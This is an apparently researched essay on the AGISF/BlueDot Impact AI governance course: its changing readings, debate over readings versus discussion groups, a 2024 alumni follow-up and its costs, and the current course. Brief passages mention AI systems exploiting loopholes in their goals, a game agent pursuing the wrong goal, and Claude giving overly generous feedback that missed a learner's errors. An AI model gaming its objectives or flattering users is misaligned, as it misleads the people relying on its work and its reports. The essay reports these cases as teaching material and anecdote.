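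Later in 2022, Ngo cut back the governance material, which now shared its week with careers and agent foundations (the mathematical study of how an AI system reasons about a world that it is part of). The only core governance readings left were Dafoe's and Clifton's, which took 50 minutes in total. Muehlhauser's became optional and Bostrom's was removed. The optional readings also covered chip supply chains, the movement of AI talent and Chinese policy.

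Ngo acknowledged that the remaining core readings covered strategy research and field-building, but not how to develop, advocate or carry out particular policies. He referred people who wanted to evaluate individual policies to the parallel governance track. Because that track was a full course, there was less reason to fit the subject into one week.

### What the governance track gave up

The full governance track replaced the four technical weeks of the summer's governance cohorts with its own material. None of its surviving material covers training from human data, breaking up tasks or interpretability in as much depth as the technical track did. It probably kept some of the motivating material, because Victoria Krakovna's article on systems that exploit loopholes in their goals was on the technical reading list and was a candidate for the first governance one.

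The technical track also taught that a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is harder to explain than loopholes. Ngo later assigned an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) in which an AI player learned to reach a coin that was always at the far end of a video-game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the player often ran past it to the end. A rule that made companies disclose and justify the reward they used in training would not have caught this fault, but a governance graduate who had learned only about loopholes might think such a rule was enough.

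The loss may have been smaller than it looks, because participants in the summer round often told the organisers that, after seven weeks of technical readings and discussions, they were still confused about this distinction and about two of the main methods for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check.

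## What did participants gain, and what became of the course?

The most direct evidence of what participants gained from the governance track is two EA Forum comments, both of which credit the reading list with nearly all the value. One participant attributed more than 95% of the value to the readings, but said this was meant to encourage others to study the curriculum on their own, not as a negative review of the discussions.

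The second comment came in May 2023, after Stein-Perlman (2023) complained in *AI strategy career pipeline* that newcomers to AI governance had few ways in and that AGISF hadn't run a governance course for a while. Will Aldred, who facilitated on the track in early 2022, replied that the curriculum provided about 90% of the course's value, so people should start reading without waiting for the next round. Aldred thought this advice would hold even if the true figure were 50%. The advice is right for someone facing a long wait, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to accept a place.

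Aldred knew the course's makers well. According to The Org's directory page *Will Aldred*, Aldred has been a community builder and director of research at EA Cambridge and has worked at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The two comments could be by the same person, since a facilitator might also say they had "participated".

Stein-Perlman answered that AGISF hadn't updated the curriculum much, and that nobody had made and shared a better one. The organisers had added some pages of their own in 2022, but the big revision didn't come until that summer. If the readings did provide 90% of the course's value, letting them go out of date was a more serious failing than running dull discussions.

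### The case for discussion groups

The organisers had taken a different view after the summer 2021 round, when their review listed accountability first among the benefits because a weekly meeting gave people a reason to finish the reading. They also valued the contacts participants made and the background a facilitator could add. Some participants said that talking to others who took AI risk seriously had made the risk seem less like science fiction, and one thought that being part of a community was probably the largest benefit.

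How much people got from the meetings depended on the group. About 83% of those who answered the closing survey felt comfortable contributing, but attendance in a few cohorts fell to zero. Only about ten people went to each of the two social events, but they found them very valuable.

These views conflict less than they seem to. A hypothetical participant might finish 30 readings in a cohort but only 10 alone. They could truthfully say later that almost all the value came from the readings, even though they would have missed two thirds of them without the cohort. Erwan acknowledged this in the 2021 review, writing that thousands of people could use the public curricula if they were motivated enough to read without a peer group.

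People who took the alignment course in early 2023 gave similar reasons for valuing the sessions. In the comments under Clifford (2023), in *Thread*, one participant listed accountability first, followed by the chance to have someone correct them when they used a term wrongly. Between sessions, this participant also explained readings in their own words to the AI model Claude and asked for corrections. Claude's feedback was too generous and missed some mistakes, but the participant still found it a great help. Another participant regretted not setting up stronger accountability.

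A few forum comments aren't enough evidence to settle the question for the governance track. People who write on the EA Forum about teaching themselves are probably better at self-study than most people, and someone who dropped out in week 3 is unlikely to post an estimate. The percentages also depend on what counts as value. A participant who wanted to understand export controls could get most of that from a paper, while one who wanted a job might benefit more from being introduced to one person, perhaps a year later.

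A fair test would randomly assign some applicants to cohorts and others to the reading list alone, then compare what they knew and did a year or two later. Nobody appears to have tried this. It would be worth doing because cohorts are expensive. At £800 per facilitator and five or six participants per group, facilitators' pay alone came to roughly £130 to £160 per participant, while letting one more person read a public web page costs almost nothing.

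### Projects and alumni

The only evidence of a governance-themed capstone project is a forum question, *what are the best ideas of how to regulate ai*. The asker wanted ideas for US regulation to use in an AGISF capstone project, and asked which government departments were working on them and who would have to do what to put them into practice. They thought that near-term rules, such as those on autonomous weapons, would be easier to achieve than rules aimed at AGI. However, the post is undated, and a technical participant could equally have written it.

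No alumnus of the 2022 governance track appears to have publicly credited it with a job or career change. The closest thing to a testimonial is from a reader who studied the public list alone in 2023 and rated many of the resources "very highly".

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* tabulates a 2023 survey in which 5 of 329 respondents named the online AGISF course, without prompting, among their four main influences. University groups had 82 mentions and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had 66. Five is a small number, though SERI MATS, a well-regarded research training programme, had only six. Some of the people who named a university group may also have read an AGISF curriculum there. The count doesn't separate the course's two tracks, so the governance track could account for none, some or all of the five mentions.

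### The 2024 follow-up of the technical course

For the technical track, BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) compared how many of the people admitted were working on AI safety at the start with how many were two years later. It used career plans from January 2022, so it evidently covers the round in which the governance track first ran in full.

The staff counted 18 people working on AI safety at the start and 123 working on it roughly full-time in 2024, out of 342 who had received an offer. For the first count, they read each person's application, including their CV or LinkedIn profile and career plans. For the second, they searched for each person online and sent out an alumni survey in January 2024. BlueDot Impact gives the 2024 share as 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%.

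Most of the increase of 105 came from 85 people who had said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot Impact credits the course only with helping them enter the field sooner and do better work. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. In the body of the post, the staff judged that "most of the 20" would not have been in the field without the course, but in the conclusion they credited it with all 20.

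At about £440 per student, 342 students cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. If "most" meant only 11 of them, the figure would be nearly £13,700. Either would be cheap for a career, and both leave out any benefit to the other 85. But both depend on what people would have done without the course, which the study could not show because it had no comparison group.

BlueDot Impact's figure of 20 implies that 103 of the 342, or 30%, would have been working in AI safety by 2024 anyway. If the true share was 25%, the course added about 37 people at £4,000 each. If it was 33%, the course added about 10 at £15,000 each. The result depends heavily on this share, and asking alumni can't settle it, because few people know what they would have done if they had missed a course two years earlier.

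Many might have entered the field anyway, since they had applied for a course on AI safety and the organisers had picked those who seemed most promising. The field also grew quickly in those two years, and BlueDot Impact says that graduates had far more opportunities by 2024. The organisers had no reliable attendance records, so the 123 "graduates" may include people who were offered a place but attended little or none of the course.

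The organisers could have made a rough comparison with the applicants they rejected. They received 450 applications and made 342 offers, so they had the CVs and plans of 108 people they turned down, and could have searched for them online in the same way. The rejected applicants would have been weaker on average, but comparing those who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one would have been more informative than asking alumni to guess.

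### Why the result doesn't carry over to governance

No equivalent study of the governance track has turned up, and it would be a mistake to apply the 36% to that track, because the two tracks drew different people and prepared them for different jobs. A programmer interested in alignment can sometimes start with an independent project, but someone who wants to work on AI policy in a government may need the right citizenship, a relevant degree and a vacancy in the right department. Success is also harder to count. A civil servant who spends a fifth of their time on AI, and handles it better because of the course, would not appear in a count of people working on AI safety full-time.

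Jobs were also scarce. Ben Garfinkel wrote in reply to Stein-Perlman that the Centre for the Governance of AI accepted about 5% of applicants to its summer fellowship and had to reject people who seemed "really promising". Peter Wildeford of the research group Rethink Priorities thought the larger problem was finding permanent work for people after a fellowship. When there are many good candidates for each post, a course can help its graduates get hired without adding anyone to the field, because they take places that others would have filled. The course may still improve the quality of the people hired, but a count of alumni in jobs would not measure that.

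### Reuse by other groups

The curriculum reached people who never applied to the course. One group advertised a "high-energy reading group" to work through it, describing it as suitable for beginners and short enough for busy people. The hosts offered each attendee a role, such as presenter, summariser, drawer of diagrams or silent participant. This was a sensible way to share a facilitator's work when specialists were hard to find.

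Another forum user thought that the reading and discussion part of Training for Good's EU Tech Policy Fellowship overlapped significantly with the AGISF programme. The fellowship also included policy training in Brussels, and some fellows spent four to six months on placement at a think tank, gaining practical experience that AGISF's readings and discussions couldn't provide.

When the track was announced in November 2021, a reader offered to have the readings converted to audio. By May 2023, the company TYPE III AUDIO had more than 50 episodes available from the alignment and governance courses combined. The governance recordings now have their own podcast, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals*.

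### BlueDot Impact and the 2023 course

BlueDot Impact separated from Cambridge Effective Altruism in 2022. It first ran another alignment course, from February to April 2023, and promised that applications for the governance course would open early that year. The governance course had still not launched in late May, when Jamie Bernardi, one of the organisers, told Stein-Perlman that it would launch within a week. Applications closed on 25 June.

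The revised course ran from July to September 2023 under a new name, AI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot Impact kept the eight weeks of reading and the four-week project, but raised the expected workload to about five hours a week, including an hour of questions and answers with an expert. The organisers grouped participants by policy expertise and suggested using the project to produce a writing sample that would help them find work.

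Participants met concrete proposals early. The 2023 notes *AGI Safety Fundamentals* include, under the first week, tests of AI models, export controls on hardware, treaties verified in ways that protect privacy, and a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory like the particle physics one near Geneva. Projects also had more structure. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's record of the course, has a project track on field-building that begins in week 9. For a later round, Drago's *AI governance project ideas* offered five examples to adapt, including imagining a good future for AI in a particular sector and working out what governance it would need. Participants in 2021 had asked for suggestions of this kind.

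### The present course

BlueDot Impact has since replaced the long course with a shorter one, described in BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*. The new course has six units, which participants can take over six weeks or in six days.

| | January–March 2022 | July–September 2023 | Frontier AI Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 weeks | 12 weeks | 6 days or 6 weeks |
| Advertised total | 22–44 hours | About 60 hours | About 40 hours |
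| Live discussion | 8 sessions of 1.5 hours | 8 sessions of about 1.5 hours | 6 sessions of 2 hours |
| Project phase | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | None |
| Price | Free | Free | Free |

All three versions include about 12 hours of live discussion, so BlueDot Impact has evidently not accepted that the readings provide nearly all of the course's value. It has also served people who prefer to study alone. In 2023, an applicant who worried that their English was too weak for the discussions was advised to work through the curriculum in their own time, and the organisation later listed a separate *AI Governance Course [Self-Paced]*.

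By 2024, BlueDot Impact had mostly stopped recruiting discussion leaders at the last minute and instead used Teaching Fellows, who each lead 5 to 10 courses and must run a mock discussion before they are hired. It also records attendance and breaks up groups that too few people attend, which should prevent cohorts from dwindling as they did in 2021.

The course's main loss is its project phase. Participants now finish with a "course roadmap" for their next step and can apply to BlueDot Impact for a grant. This suits an experienced lawyer or engineer who already has work to show an employer, but a student with no writing sample has to find time and feedback to produce one after the course.
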